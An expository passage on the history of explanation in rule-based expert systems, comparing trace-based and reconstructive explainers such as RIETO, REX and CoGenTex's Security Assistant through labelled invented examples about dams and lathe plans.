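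The developers used explanation to collect the knowledge. They took a typical plan from a filing cabinet and asked an expert to explain it, using textbook passages and his own experience. This took less effort than having him solve a new problem, and it produced material for explaining plans as well as for making them. They stored the passages and remarks as text, then translated them step by step into formal rules. Each rule kept a link to its original wording and could also link to its source and a reason. For instance, one rule requires a cutting speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8 for the rough cutting of cast iron, and the attached reason is that the tool otherwise wears heavily.

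Fennel and Johannes recommend something similar for any rule-based system. They suggest that engineers write rules in the form "if, then, because" and pay close attention to the earliest interviews with the expert, which some people in the field thought yielded better material for explaining than for solving problems.

RIETO takes the problem, the finished plan and a question about one value in the plan. It makes no use of the solver's trace. Suppose the user asks why the cutting speed is 500:

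1. RIETO collects every rule and recommendation that has cutting speed in its conclusion, whatever value it gives.
2. It keeps those that apply to this problem, which it tests by trying to prove their conditions from the problem description. The proofs supply the facts for the explanation.
3. It keeps those whose conclusions agree with the plan.
4. Of the ones left, it prefers the most specific. A rule about cast iron beats a rule about metals in general, and a narrow range of speeds beats a wide one.

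It then prints the stored wording of the winning rule. If several rules tie, it prints the first and mentions that it has more.

The third test covers the whole plan, not just the value in question. Suppose the plan combines a speed of 500 with a feed of 0.9. The cast-iron rule permits that speed, so it could be a logically correct reason for choosing it. But the plan breaks the rule's limit on feed. RIETO therefore discards the rule, because quoting it would suggest that the rule supports the plan.

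Kühn and Birk base the procedure on a definition of explanation from the philosophy of science, citing Carl Hempel. Let *E* be the statement to be explained, *T* a set of general statements, and *A* a set of facts about the case. The explanation *X* = *T* ∪ *A* must entail *E*, must not contain *E*, and must contain only what the deduction needs. When *E* concerns a particular case, neither *T* nor *A* can be empty. RIETO restricts *T* to a single rule, and *A* then consists of the facts that satisfy the rule's conditions.

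In the dam example, if *E* is "the hazard is high uplift", this definition puts rule D3 in *T* and its three conditions in *A*: the dam is concrete, the leak runs under the base, and the drains have clogged. MYCIN's HOW command would have printed the same rule and conditions. A reconstructive explainer that knows only the solver's rules can therefore give the same answer as the trace, so any improvement has to come from additional knowledge.

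RIETO stores much of that extra knowledge in the links. In a sample session, the user asks why a cutting insert has size 15, and RIETO prints a rule that recommends a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section. The user then asks why the rule is valid, and then for its source, which is a basic textbook on lathing. RIETO explains a rule by printing the reason the developers linked to it, and can't explain the rule if they linked none. Unlike XPLAIN's Writer, it does not derive a rule from deeper principles.

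RIETO can also compare the plan with a value that the user would have expected. If some applicable rules agree with the user's value and none agree with the plan, RIETO reports that the user's value is better and gives the most specific arguments for it. If some agree with the plan and none with the user's value, it gives the arguments for the plan. If there are rules that agree with each, it shows them in three groups and leaves the user to judge: those that favour only the plan, those that favour only the user's value, and those that fit both.

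Wick reports that participants at a 1993 workshop concluded that in trace-based systems the solver's method was mainly useful for comparisons of this kind, such as "what if" and "why not". They also thought that reconstruction could remove the need to consult the method, at least for some classes of user. RIETO supports this view for a user who wants to know whether 800 would have been a worse speed. But it can't show whether the solver ever considered 800, and it has no "how" command.

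The answers to "why" can be one-sided. Once a single rule passes the third test, RIETO prints support for the plan and leaves out any applicable rules that point to a different value. To see those rules, the user has to ask "why not" or use a separate "info" command that lists every applicable rule. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that the third test introduces a bias in favour of the given solution. But if no applicable rule agrees with the plan, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that suggest other values.

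### Using the explanation to check the answer

An explainer that can fail to find support for a conclusion could be useful to the expert system as well as to the user. Wick describes three ways of connecting the two. In the simplest, the explainer communicates the result after the expert system finishes its work. In a closer arrangement, the expert system calls the explainer while it is still reasoning, but keeps the same overall strategy. For example, it might use the explainer to find out how certain hypotheses could have arisen, and assign more confidence to those that several methods support.

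In the closest arrangement, an explanation can change the expert system's strategy. Wick compares this to describing a problem to someone and noticing, halfway through, something you had missed. Trace-based techniques have trouble doing this because their explanations start from what the solver has already used. A separate explainer can introduce facts and hypotheses from outside the line of reasoning. Wick thinks this could help most where nobody knows whether the system's strategy is sound, such as when it has learned its rules from experience. Trying to justify such a rule might reveal exceptions that the learning program had not found.

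A plausible example is a program that learned D5 from the records of dams whose reservoirs stayed full. It would not have learned the third condition, that the reservoir level has not dropped. A second program with a model of how seepage works would find the missing exception when it tried to justify "reduced flow means clogged drains", because a lower reservoir also reduces the flow.

Wick suggests these arrangements but reports no trials of them. A second method's support is also a reason for more confidence in a hypothesis only if the two methods make different mistakes. RIETO and its solver share a knowledge base, so one wrong rule could shape a plan and then be used to justify it. A program with its own knowledge, like REX, has a better chance of catching the error, provided that its engineers didn't get that knowledge from the same expert or chapter.

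Other researchers came to accept part of this view. Wick recalls heated arguments at the 1988 and 1990 workshops over whether explanation was a primary task for an expert system, equal to solving the problem. He reports that most participants supported the idea in 1993, but that serious questions remained open. Wick was himself a proponent and was giving his own perspective on the discussion.

### The dam argument rebuilt

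Engineers were building real expert systems for dams in these years. *An expert system for field inspection of concrete dams* (Franck and Krauthammer, 1989) describes one in two parts. But the rules D1 to D5 are invented, and so are the second program and its knowledge below.

The second program receives the verdict, high uplift, and two findings: the flow from the drains has dropped, and water is rising at the toe. It doesn't receive the trace. Its own knowledge is a set of causal links such as a textbook might contain:

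- L1: Water from the reservoir seeps under a dam and pushes up on its base.
- L2: Working drains let this water out and keep the pressure low.
- L3: Clogged drains let less water out, so the flow from them drops.
- L4: Clogged drains leave more water under the dam, so the upward pressure rises.
- L5: Water trapped under the dam can come to the surface at the toe.
- L6: A lower reservoir sends less water under the dam, so the flow from the drains drops and the upward pressure falls.
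- L7: Upward pressure offsets part of the dam's weight, so the dam slides more easily.

The program works back from the verdict. L4 links clogged drains to high uplift, so the program checks whether clogged drains would also account for the two findings, and L3 and L5 show that they would. It also tries L6, which explains the reduced flow by a lower reservoir, but abandons that route because a lower reservoir would reduce the uplift and so doesn't lead to the verdict. It adds L1 and L2 for a reader who doesn't know what the drains are for, and L7 to show why the pressure matters. Finally, it puts the links in causal order and writes them out.

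Here is the result beside an explanation that follows the trace:

| Trace-based explanation | Rebuilt explanation |
|---|---|
| The hazard is high uplift because the dam is concrete, the leak runs under the base, and the drains have clogged (D3). The leak runs under the base because the downstream face is dry and water is rising at the toe (D4). The drains have clogged because the foundation has drains, their flow has dropped, and the reservoir level has not dropped (D5). | Water from the reservoir seeps under the dam and pushes up on its base. Drains in the foundation normally let this water out and keep the pressure low. The drains here have clogged, so less water flows from them and more stays under the dam. Some of it is coming up at the toe. The upward pressure is now high, and the dam could slide more easily. |

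The next table compares the rebuilt argument with what the solver did. "Used" means the solver also relied on the step, "added" means only the explanation contains it, and "dropped" means only the solver relied on it.

| Step | Status | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| The dam is concrete. | Dropped | The owner knows this already. |
| The solver tries the open-joint rule, D2, which fails. | Dropped | It has no place in an argument for high uplift. |
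| The downstream face is dry. | Dropped | The solver needed it to locate the leak. |
| Water is rising at the toe. | Used | The solver took it as a clue to the leak's path. Here it is an effect of the trapped water. |
| The leak runs under the base. | Used | The explanation arrives at it through L1 and L5. |
| Seeping water pushes up on the base. | Added | L1 |
| The foundation has drains. | Used | The solver asked about this before asking about the flow. |
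| Drains keep the pressure low. | Added | L2 |
| The flow from the drains has dropped. | Used | |
| The reservoir level has not dropped. | Dropped | No link in the chosen route depends on it. |
| The drains have clogged. | Used | The second program worked this out for itself. |
| Clogged drains leave more water under the dam. | Added | L4 |
| Trapped water comes up at the toe. | Added | L5 |
| The uplift is high. | Used | The verdict |
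| Upward pressure makes sliding easier. | Added | L7 |

For most readers the right-hand version is the better explanation, because it shows what clogged drains have to do with uplift.

Leaving the reservoir level out of the explanation is harder to justify, because the solver checked it to rule out a harmless reason for the reduced flow. The second program was looking for causes of high uplift, and it passed over the steady reservoir level because that causes nothing in this story. A search of this kind tends to miss facts that count against rival explanations, because they aren't on the causal path to the conclusion. The program also reads some links backwards, from effect to cause. Clogged drains would reduce the flow, but reduced flow doesn't prove that the drains have clogged. Southwick calls it a risky leap to go from a little data to a hypothesis that would account for it. The reservoir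 check makes the leap reasonable, but the owner has no way of knowing that the check was made.

Giving the second program the verdict in advance makes the problem worse. In the earlier false alarm, D5 has lost its third condition and the operators have lowered the reservoir. Under L6, a lower reservoir reduces the flow, but the second program rejects that explanation because its argument must end in high uplift, and it prints the same paragraph as before. If it also received the reservoir reading, its findings would include a harmless cause for the reduced flow, and it could report, as RIETO does in such cases, that it cannot justify the verdict. Whoever chooses which findings to pass on therefore also decides, perhaps without realising it, which of the solver's mistakes the explainer could detect.

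### Coupling and the reader

Wick's first argument for loosening the coupling concerns the engineers. When explanations come from the trace, what a system can explain depends on the problem it solves, how it represents the object, and its method of solution. A program that diagnoses faults produces different explanations from one that designs parts, and a model of what each component does supports different explanations from a model of how the components fit together. These choices affect the explanations users read, so engineers have had to consider explanation when making them, though Wick remarks that they often realised this only in retrospect. A separate explainer could free them from much of this concern.

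How loose the coupling should be depends on the reader. Fennel and Johannes compare this to software manuals, where the user's guide and the programmer's guide to the same product should differ greatly. Kühn and Birk keep the trace for the knowledge engineer and group the domain expert mostly with the end user. They think it may be best to disregard the trace completely for both the expert and the end user, since its contents are suited to computation.

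The dam example can show what different amounts of coupling would do, although these settings are invented, not REX's. At the tightest setting, the explainer may only trim or reword the solver's steps. This gives either the left-hand version above or the full record with the failed open-joint rule, which helps an engineer more than the owner.

A looser setting might let the explainer add anything it likes, as long as it includes every fact that a successful rule tested. The reservoir level would then return to the rebuilt version in a sentence such as "The reservoir has not fallen, so that can't be why the drains are running slowly." The explanation gets longer, and it must also include the dry downstream face and the fact that the dam is concrete. But a dam engineer could check the argument against the possibilities she would have considered herself. If D5 had lost its condition, the sentence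 about the reservoir would be missing, and she might notice.

At the loosest setting, the explainer must keep the solver's verdict but may support it with any evidence on file. Suppose the dam has pressure gauges under its base, which the solver never consulted because its rules don't mention them. The explainer could write that the gauges show a steep rise in pressure since the spring. This may well be the most convincing argument for the owner, and it is a better reason to believe the verdict than anything in D1 to D5. An owner who accepts it has good grounds for acting on this verdict, but because it isn't evidence that the rules work, it gives them no reason to trust the solver's next verdict, at a dam without gauges.

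Fennel and Johannes would not go this far. They accept that the explanation needn't reflect all of the reasoning, and they consider even an artificially constructed tree of steps very useful. But they want the explanation to give the user at least a "feeling" for the structure of the problem and the search strategy. In the dam example, that might mean adding a sentence alongside the gauge readings, saying that the program considered an open joint and rejected it because the leak runs under the base.

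## How far an explanation may depart from the reasoning, 1990 to 1995

Fennel and Johannes want an artificial tree of steps to give a "feeling" for the problem and the search. They don't define this feeling, but their design suggests what they meant. Their expert system has four layers: a database of facts, a hierarchy of objects, rules about those objects, and strategy rules that control which of the other rules the system checks. The explanation system has four matching layers, each with background on its counterpart. For a fact, this includes where the figure came from and when someone last updated it. For a rule, it includes who proposed it and which past cases it came from.

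Unlike Wick and Thompson, Fennel and Johannes don't require the explainer to be able to solve the original problem. The explainer keeps the solver's way of organising the problem, even if it leaves out many of the solver's steps. At the dam, an artificial tree might show "hazard" with two branches, "open joint" and "high uplift", with the open joint crossed out because the leak runs under the base. The tree would omit the engine's detour from D2 to D4 and back, but the owner would still see both candidates and the fact that eliminated one of them. Fennel and Johannes also think an explanation should cover only the part of the solution that the listener didn't understand, so they don't count every omitted step as a fault.

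### A real outline with prepared details

Fennel also worked on a system of this kind at Boeing. *Graphical Explanation in an Expert System for Space Station Freedom Rack Integration* (Craig, Cutts and colleagues, 1990) describes an expert system that helps engineers decide where to put equipment racks on a planned space station. The system checks a position against constraints and answers CAN or CAN NOT. If the answer is CAN NOT, it briefly explains why.

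If an experienced engineer asks for more, the system shows a chart of the constraints, each reduced to a keyword, and can highlight the one the position breaks. A novice gets a longer description of the problem. The system also has a picture for the noise constraint, which divides the living module into a zone for noisy racks, a quiet zone for the crew's quarters, and a buffer between them.

The highlighting shows a result of the analysis, so it is faithful to what the system did. But people prepared most of the explanatory material beforehand, and the noise picture would look the same whatever steps led the system to that constraint. Craig and colleagues write that the highlighted keyword was often enough for the domain experts, and that the material behind it served other audiences.

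This arrangement suits refusals best, because one broken constraint is a complete reason to refuse a position, while permission depends on the rack passing every constraint that applies. When the answer was CAN, the system used the "how" facility of its commercial software to show a trace of the control rules it had invoked and the constraints it had checked. Craig and colleagues wanted to expand these explanations.

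They also explained part of the search strategy without listing any steps. For racks that carry laboratory payloads, the system checks the supply of utilities early, because payloads differ widely in what they need and most integration problems arise there. An engineer can understand this strategy from a graphic that shows how few interface plates the racks in the laboratory have in common.

Prepared material covers only what people notice needs explaining. Craig and colleagues call their first attempt at explaining the knowledge base "woefully inadequate", and they realised this only when someone unfamiliar with the space station joined the team. For example, nobody had recorded why racks that need windows could not go on the wall that faces forward in orbit, because the team had come to regard the reason as common sense. Meteors are more likely to hit that wall, and windows are already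 a safety hazard.

### RIETO works without a trace

Kühn and Birk's explanations don't follow the steps of the search or even its outline. RIETO, their system for explaining lathe plans, can explain a plan made by the solver, an expert or the user. A plan made by a person has no execution trace, so the explanation can't depend on one.

They define an explanation as general statements and facts that together entail the value in question. This definition doesn't depend on how the solver arrived at that value. RIETO's four criteria for choosing a rule don't refer to the solver's steps either. In order, they are question pertinence (the rule's conclusion concerns the attribute in question), problem adequacy (the rule applies to the case), solution consistency (the rule agrees with the whole plan) and specificity.

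Kühn and Birk deliberately excluded the plan's value from the first two criteria, so that rules recommending a different value stay available in case the plan deserves criticism.

If no rule meets the first two criteria, RIETO reports that it can't give an explanation. The plan may still be good, but the knowledge base has no rule that applies to this value in this case. The user has more reason to doubt the plan when some rules apply but RIETO can't justify the value from any of them.

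### A "why not" question with three rules

Suppose that a plan for a cast-iron part proposes a cutting speed of 500 metres per minute, and the user asks why it isn't 800. Three rules apply, all invented for this example:

- **Wear rule:** for cast iron, keep the speed below 600, because the tool otherwise wears out quickly.
- **Edge rule:** with this cutting insert, keep the speed above 400, because metal otherwise sticks to the edge.
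- **Deadline rule:** for an urgent order, keep the speed above 700.

RIETO tests each rule against the plan as it stands, and again with 800 in place of 500:

| Rule | Speed of 500 | Speed of 800 | How RIETO presents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear: below 600 | Agrees | Conflicts | For 500 and against 800 |
| Edge: above 400 | Agrees | Agrees | For both |
| Deadline: above 700 | Conflicts | Agrees | For 800 and against 500 |

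The set of applicable rules that agree with 500 is *K*₅₀₀ = {wear, edge}, and the set that agrees with 800 is *K*₈₀₀ = {edge, deadline}. Neither set is empty, so RIETO shows all three groups and leaves the user to decide whether meeting the deadline justifies wearing the tool.

If only the wear rule applied, *K*₈₀₀ would be empty, and RIETO would present that rule as an argument for 500 and against 800. If only the deadline rule applied, *K*₅₀₀ would be empty, and RIETO would report to the user that 800 is better. Kühn and Birk don't discuss what happens when both sets are empty, as they would be if the only applicable rule required a speed above 900. Taken literally, their procedure would rate 800 as the better value without any argument for it.

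The answer also doesn't show how much each rule should count. The knowledge base distinguishes strict rules, which a plan must always satisfy, from recommendations, which it should satisfy when possible. The four criteria don't use this distinction. If the wear rule were strict and the deadline rule a recommendation, 800 would be unacceptable, but RIETO would still sort the rules into the same three groups. The user would have to infer the difference from the wording of the rules.

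A user who asks only "why 500?" learns much less. The deadline rule conflicts with the plan, so RIETO drops it. It chooses between the other two by comparing the ranges they allow. When two ranges overlap, it treats the shorter one as more specific. The wear rule allows speeds from 0 to 600 and the edge rule sets no upper limit, so RIETO prints the wear rule if the two rules fit the problem equally well.

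Suppose the solver had proposed 800 for the same order. RIETO would drop the wear rule. The deadline rule's range lies entirely inside the edge rule's, so RIETO would print the deadline rule. With the same knowledge base and the same order, RIETO would give the user a sensible reason for whichever value the solver had proposed, 500 or 800.

### Does this deceive the user?

Kühn and Birk themselves raise the objection that the user may come away with a false belief about how the solver works if the explanation uses different knowledge from the solver. They ask what good a convincing explanation is when nothing guarantees that the solver applied that knowledge to this problem, or will apply it to similar ones.

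The solver might have used only the edge rule and chosen 500 as a round number comfortably above 400. RIETO would still print the wear rule, because that rule is more specific. The explanation would be true, but the user might conclude that the solver protects the tool from wear. If the next cast-iron job used an insert that needs a speed above 650, the solver could pick 700 and wear out the tool.

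Moore and Paris would have objected to this explanation because it fails their requirement of fidelity. RIETO uses the same knowledge base as the solver, as they recommend, but it does not use the solver's reasoning. It prints stored sentences, which may no longer match the program after someone changes a rule.

Kühn and Birk accept the objection for developers, who need a trace. An end user, they argue, mostly needs an accurate assessment of the proposed solution, and they compare three solutions to the same problem:

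- *S*ₒ is the optimal solution, the one that works best in practice.
- *S*ₚ is the solution that the solver proposes.
- *S*ₑ is the solution for which the explainer has the most convincing arguments.

Ideally all three are the same. The solver misleads the user if *S*ₚ is far from *S*ₒ, and the explainer does so if *S*ₑ is far from *S*ₒ. The distance between *S*ₚ and *S*ₑ matters less to the user. A trace-based explainer always argues for *S*ₚ, even when *S*ₚ is poor.

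They also expect *S*ₑ to be better than *S*ₚ, even though both come from one knowledge base. The solver probably had to ignore some relevant knowledge to find any solution at all, while RIETO can focus on one value and consider everything relevant to it. An explainer that recommends *S*ₑ would then help the user more than one that defends *S*ₚ.

### Where the reply falls short

The reply is persuasive for someone who has one plan to approve and can ask about each value in it. If the speed is right, it matters little to this person whether the solver chose it for the reason RIETO gives. The reply doesn't help the machinist in the earlier example, who went on to rely on the solver for a second job. The objection, as they state it, also covers similar problems in the future, but their reply deals only with the solution at hand.

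It also assumes that the explainer's judgement is at least as good as the solver's. RIETO has the same rules, but it never works out *S*ₑ as a complete plan. It evaluates one value at a time, which can be a disadvantage because the values depend on one another. Suppose the knowledge base contains a strict rule that at speeds above 700, the cut must be shallower than 3 millimetres, and the plan has a cut of 5 millimetres. A user asks whether 800 would be a better speed. Speed appears only in the rule's condition, and the conclusion is about depth, so the rule fails the question pertinence criterion and RIETO doesn't consider it. If the deadline rule were the only other one that applied, RIETO would tell the user that 800 is better, although a 5-millimetre cut at that speed would break the strict rule. A solver that had to settle speed and depth together would be more likely to avoid this mistake.

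A separate knowledge base like REX's makes the assumption harder to defend. Its engineers can give it textbook principles that are clear but less accurate than the rules a specialist has refined over years. The explainer might then fail to justify a good answer, or might persuade the user to prefer a worse one.

The reply also describes an explainer that recommends *S*ₑ, whereas RIETO's answers to "why" are biased towards *S*ₚ. In the example with three rules, a user who asks "why 500?" doesn't find out that the urgent order is a reason to go faster. The "why not" and "info" commands bring RIETO much closer to the assessment of quality that Kühn and Birk promise, but a user who doesn't suspect a problem has little reason to use them.

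One remedy would be to print the strongest opposing rule with every answer to "why". RIETO has already found that rule by the time it applies the consistency criterion, so this would need little extra work. Explanations would be longer and might reassure some users less, but less reassurance may be appropriate when the knowledge base contains good arguments on both sides.

### When the solver and explainer share a mistake

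Suppose an engineer entered the wear rule with a limit of 600 when the correct limit is 450. The solver applies the rule and chooses 500. RIETO then finds the same rule and gives it as the reason. *S*ₚ and *S*ₑ agree, but both are wrong. In terms of the three solutions, both programs mislead the user, who sees only that the plan has support.

A made-up calculation shows how much this can matter. Assume that 90% of plans are good and that the explainer finds support for 95% of the good ones. Let *q* be the share of bad plans for which it also finds support. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a plan is good when the explainer supports it is

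(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × *q*).

The last column gives the chance that a plan is good when the explainer finds no support for it:

| Bad plans that get support (*q*) | Chance the plan is good, with support | Chance the plan is good, without support |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 36% |
| 60% | 93% | 53% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% |

When *q* is 20%, support is mildly reassuring and failure to find it is a serious warning. When *q* is 95%, the explainer supports good and bad plans equally often, so its support provides no evidence about the plan. The chance that the plan is good stays at 90% after the user reads the explanation, even if the explanation is clear and every statement in it is correct.

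RIETO probably has a high *q* for plans made by its own solver. If the solver got a speed by applying a rule from the shared knowledge base, RIETO will normally find that rule again, because it has speed in its conclusion, applied to the problem and agrees with the value chosen. Support could still fail if the plan breaks another part of the same rule, such as its limit on feed, or if RIETO can't prove the rule's conditions from the problem description. Otherwise the solver's own rule is enough to pass the plan, even if the rule is wrong. RIETO is a better check on plans that people made by other means, because a supporting rule isn't guaranteed to exist.

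RIETO accepts plans from any source, so a developer could estimate *q* quite easily by making some values in good plans worse and counting how often RIETO still finds support. To see the effect of shared mistakes, the developer could also corrupt a rule, let the solver make a plan with it, and run RIETO on the result. Kühn and Birk report neither test and give no measurements of how far *S*ₚ or *S*ₑ was from the best plan.

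Two features of RIETO might help a careful user catch the shared mistake in the wear rule. First, RIETO prints the stored wording rather than translating the formal rule. If the engineer made the mistake when turning a correct sentence into a formal rule, RIETO would give "keep the speed below 450" as its reason for a speed of 500, and the contradiction would be easy to see. The mismatch between text and program that worries Moore and Paris would be useful here. Second, if the stored sentence is wrong too, the user can ask for the source and look up the limit in the textbook. Neither feature helps if the textbook itself is wrong.

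When the same people build a solver and its explainer, both programs may lack a rule that everyone on the team takes for granted. Such shared omissions are harder to catch, since there is no faulty sentence to look up. At Boeing, a newcomer who didn't share the team's assumptions exposed the missing reasons. An engineer from outside the team could find a missing rule by reading the rules, or by asking RIETO's "info" question and noticing that an expected rule doesn't appear.

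### Letting the explanation change the answer

Participants at the 1993 workshop that Wick describes concluded that explanation needs six models: artifact, solution, process, domain, control of the reasoning, and user. RIETO works mainly from the solution and domain models. The outline that Fennel and Johannes want also requires a model of control, because it must show how the system searched. The participants also decided that their original analysis, based on the type of problem, model and method, had left out the user and the context. That fits the disagreement over deception, where how far an explanation may depart from the reasoning depends on who is asking and whether they will rely on the system again.

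Wick proposes letting the explainer's support raise the solver's own confidence. By the calculation above, whether this is justified depends on *q*: support should raise confidence from 90% to 98% if *q* is 20%, but not at all if *q* is 95%. If a solver consulted RIETO about its own plans and counted every supporting rule as new evidence, it would become more confident just because RIETO had found the rule the solver had already used.

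The workshop participants expected people to provide most of the explanations that change a solver's whole strategy. A user might explain something about the problem to the system, which would then switch to a strategy that fits the problem better. Wick thinks a reconstructive explainer could have the same effect.

If the second program could change the solver's conclusion, the explanation would no longer be separate from the reasoning. Take the false alarm at the dam, where D5 has lost its third condition and the operators have lowered the reservoir. Suppose the second program receives the reservoir reading and reports that the lower level accounts for the reduced flow, and the solver withdraws its verdict of high uplift. If the owner asks why the alarm has gone, the second program can answer from its own knowledge that less water is reaching the drains because the reservoir is lower. This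 is also the actual reason the system changed its conclusion.

The same can be true when the verdict stands. If the solver issues a warning only when the second program can support it and finds no harmless explanation for the findings, the rebuilt argument is part of why the owner received the warning. It still doesn't describe how the solver first concluded that uplift was high, so an engineer looking for the fault in D5 would need the solver's trace. To show the owner that the second program's argument affected the outcome, the system would also have to record what the two programs exchanged and what the solver did in response.

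## The cost of reasoning twice and the Security Assistant's answer, 1998

A second problem solver can catch mistakes that a rule trace would repeat, but somebody has to build it and keep it up to date. In 1998 six researchers at the company CoGenTex, including Barzilay and McCullough, objected to this extra work and to the work required by the Explainable Expert Systems framework (EES). Their paper, *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, proposed a design meant to avoid both. They tried it on the Security Assistant, a program that advises software engineers on protecting a computer system.

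### Two complaints about engineering

EES generates an expert system's rules from more abstract knowledge. Barzilay and colleagues report that developers of expert systems had been slow to adopt it. A developer who only wants correct answers can write the rules directly, and so sees the abstract layer as extra work with no benefit. Barzilay and colleagues also doubt that the same person will usually be an expert both in a field and in explaining it.

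They offer little evidence on why developers stayed away. They mention a popular textbook that stresses explanation twice in its introduction and never returns to it in the remaining 600 pages, but they don't cite any project that considered EES and rejected it. By 1991, Moore and Paris could list four systems built with EES, including one for diagnosing faults in a space station. The demands of EES may have put developers off, but many weren't adopting less demanding methods either. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, found that real applications seldom used any of the published methods, and that most expert systems of their day explained themselves less well than MYCIN had.

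Abstract knowledge can improve the reasoning. Swartout found a medical mistake in the old digitalis program by writing down its principles. But such a benefit comes late and isn't certain, while the developer has to write the abstract knowledge before the program can run.

REX spares the developer this work because it leaves the expert system unchanged, but Barzilay and colleagues complain that it repeats the reasoning. After the expert system has reasoned from the data to a conclusion, REX looks for a causal chain from the same data to the same conclusion. According to Lacave and Díez, REX filters a set of clues about the expert system's reasoning, searches its own explanation knowledge for concepts that justify them, and translates the result into English.

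The complaint concerns staff more than computing time, because somebody has to give the explainer enough knowledge to reason about dams or infections a second time. Barzilay and colleagues would rather leave that reasoning to experts in the field and hire a different specialist to work on communication. Wick had argued against separating reasoning from explanation so cleanly, on grounds they call philosophical, and they reply with practical reasons for doing so.

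Repeating the reasoning is useful when the second program has its own knowledge, because that program may fail to support a bad verdict, which warns the user. For a developer who needs only a readable account of the verdict, this check is unwanted extra work.

### Three kinds of knowledge and who writes them

Barzilay and colleagues propose a design in which the expert system fills in a second description of the problem while it reasons. A specialist has created this description purely for explaining things to people. When the expert system finishes, the material for the explanation is already there, and a text planner only has to put it into words.

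The design relies on a division of knowledge by what it is for and who is responsible for it. The dam examples in this table are invented:

| Kind of knowledge | What it contains | Who writes it | At the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning domain knowledge | The facts and rules needed to solve the problem | The domain expert, with a knowledge engineer | Rules D1 to D5 |
| Communication domain knowledge | Facts about the field in the form that people need for discussing it, including some that the solver doesn't use | A communication engineer | Drains let water out from under the dam |
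| Domain communication knowledge | Ways of explaining things in this field | A communication engineer | Tell an owner about the hazard before its cause |

The last two names are easy to confuse, and Lacave and Díez print "communication domain knowledge" for both. Only domain communication knowledge involves the reader. For example, the fact that drains let water out is true for any reader, but whether to mention it depends on what the reader already knows, so a rule about when to mention it is domain communication knowledge. Barzilay and colleagues concede that the two kinds may be hard to separate in a working program. From here on, "communication model" means the description of the field, and "text planner" means the part that contains the knowledge of how to explain it.

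A text planner may also be reusable. Barzilay and colleagues suggest that expert systems for car repair and helicopter repair might share one, since both would explain repairs. Each system would still need its own communication model.

### From rule to graph to text

The Security Assistant first asks the user about the system's sites, components and assets, and which kinds of damage worry them. It adds other kinds of damage each important asset could suffer, and looks for a defence that directly prevents each one. If no single defence is enough, it works out which attacks could cause the damage and what conditions would make those attacks possible, then looks for defences against those conditions. It can repeat this several times. It then outputs a list of undefended assets with recommended defences for each.

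Barzilay and colleagues give the example of a malicious user who modifies a database. The program can't recommend disabling every editor on the system. But the user must gain illegal access before modifying anything, so a defence against illegal access also protects the database.

A longer case concerns a data asset called "ftdplan" at a site called Ramstein. The danger is substitution, in which someone replaces the data. The program recommends nondiscretionary security measures, which are access restrictions that individual users can't relax. Barzilay and colleagues describe the program's reasoning in words, so the two rules below are an invented version of its last step:

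- **Solver's rule:** If an illegal local login would make illegal access possible, and nondiscretionary measures at the site prevent illegal local logins, recommend those measures for the site.
- **Added rule:** If the solver recommends a defence for a site, put the defence, the site and the thing prevented into the communication model, and link them.

The added rule contributes nothing to the recommendation. It only copies the result into a form suited to explanation. Similar rules copy the other steps, and the filled-in model is called the content representation graph. This table follows the case in the order in which the solver would reason:

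| What the solver concludes | Link in the graph | Corresponding part of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct modification could lead to substitution of ftdplan. | Direct modification *causes* substitution | Direct modification may cause substitution. |
| Illegal access would make direct modification possible. | Illegal access *enables* direct modification | Illegal access may enable direct modification of ftdplan. |
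| An illegal local login would give illegal access. | Illegal local login *enables* illegal access | An illegal local login may enable illegal access. |
| Nondiscretionary measures at Ramstein would stop such a login. | Measures *prevent* illegal local login; measures *associated with* Ramstein | The measures prevent illegal local login to the Ramstein system. |

The finished text reverses the solver's order. It opens with the recommendation and its purpose, then goes from the login to illegal access, modification, and finally substitution. The solver had to start from the danger because it hadn't yet found the defence, but the reader already has the recommendation and wants to know what it achieves.

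The text describes each of the attacker's steps with "may". The solver has separate relations for likely and possible attack methods, each connecting an asset, a location and a method, but the communication model includes neither. A reader therefore can't tell from "may" whether the solver classed an attack method as likely or only possible.

### What happens to a five-place relation

The solver's own "prevent" relation has five places, which hold the defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the locations where it prevents that damage, and any damages that negate the defence. With some invented values, an entry for Ramstein might be:

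prevent₅(nondiscretionary measures, Ramstein, illegal local login, Ramstein, theft of an administrator's password)

The communication model has room for only two of these:

prevent₂(nondiscretionary measures, illegal local login)

In the simplest mapping, prevent₂(*d*, *m*) would hold whenever prevent₅(*d*, *l*, *m*, *p*, *n*) holds for some *l*, *p* and *n*. The solver needs all five values together to avoid recommending a defence that works at the wrong site. Barzilay and colleagues claim that two-place relations are closer to how people think about the world, and these relations also make for shorter sentences.

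A separate link between the defence and the site preserves the location. Another link marks one of these relations as the purpose of the other, which corresponds to "in order to" in the statement that Ramstein requires the measures in order to prevent substitution. But the shorter relation cannot represent the exception for a stolen password. A reader would learn that the measures prevent illegal logins, but not when they fail. Similarly, the owner of the dam read about clogged drains without learning that the solver had checked the reservoir. The communication engineer could add another relation for such exceptions if she knows that the solver tracks them.

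The model must also include the information the planner needs to choose and order the facts. The communication engineer marks every relation and attribute as either more important or less important, so that the planner can shorten an explanation by dropping the less important ones. For example, the fact that a defence prevents a damage ranks above the fact that a component has a mission. Each concept has a key attribute, such as the name of a site, that identifies it in the text. Some facts may appear only alongside others. For instance, the planner shouldn't mention that a defence prevents an attack unless it also mentions the damage that the attack would cause.

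Barzilay and colleagues built two kinds of explanation from the same graph. The on-screen version is one sentence saying that Ramstein requires nondiscretionary measures, followed by two clickable questions about which damage the measures prevent and which assets they protect. The printed version has to include the whole argument because its readers can't click for more detail. Switching between the two requires a different text plan but no change to the solver or the graph.

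### The six-step method

The method divides the work between the domain expert, the knowledge engineer and the communication engineer:

1. The knowledge engineer builds the expert system with the domain expert's help, using whatever tools they like.
2. The domain expert writes several sample explanations for cases that the system can handle.
3. The communication engineer analyses the samples. She records the concepts they mention as a communication model, and records separately how the texts are organised.
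4. With the other two, she works out how the solver's terms correspond to those in the model, and revises the model if necessary.
5. The knowledge engineer adds rules that make the solver fill in the model as it reasons.
6. The communication engineer designs a text planner that turns the filled-in model into text.

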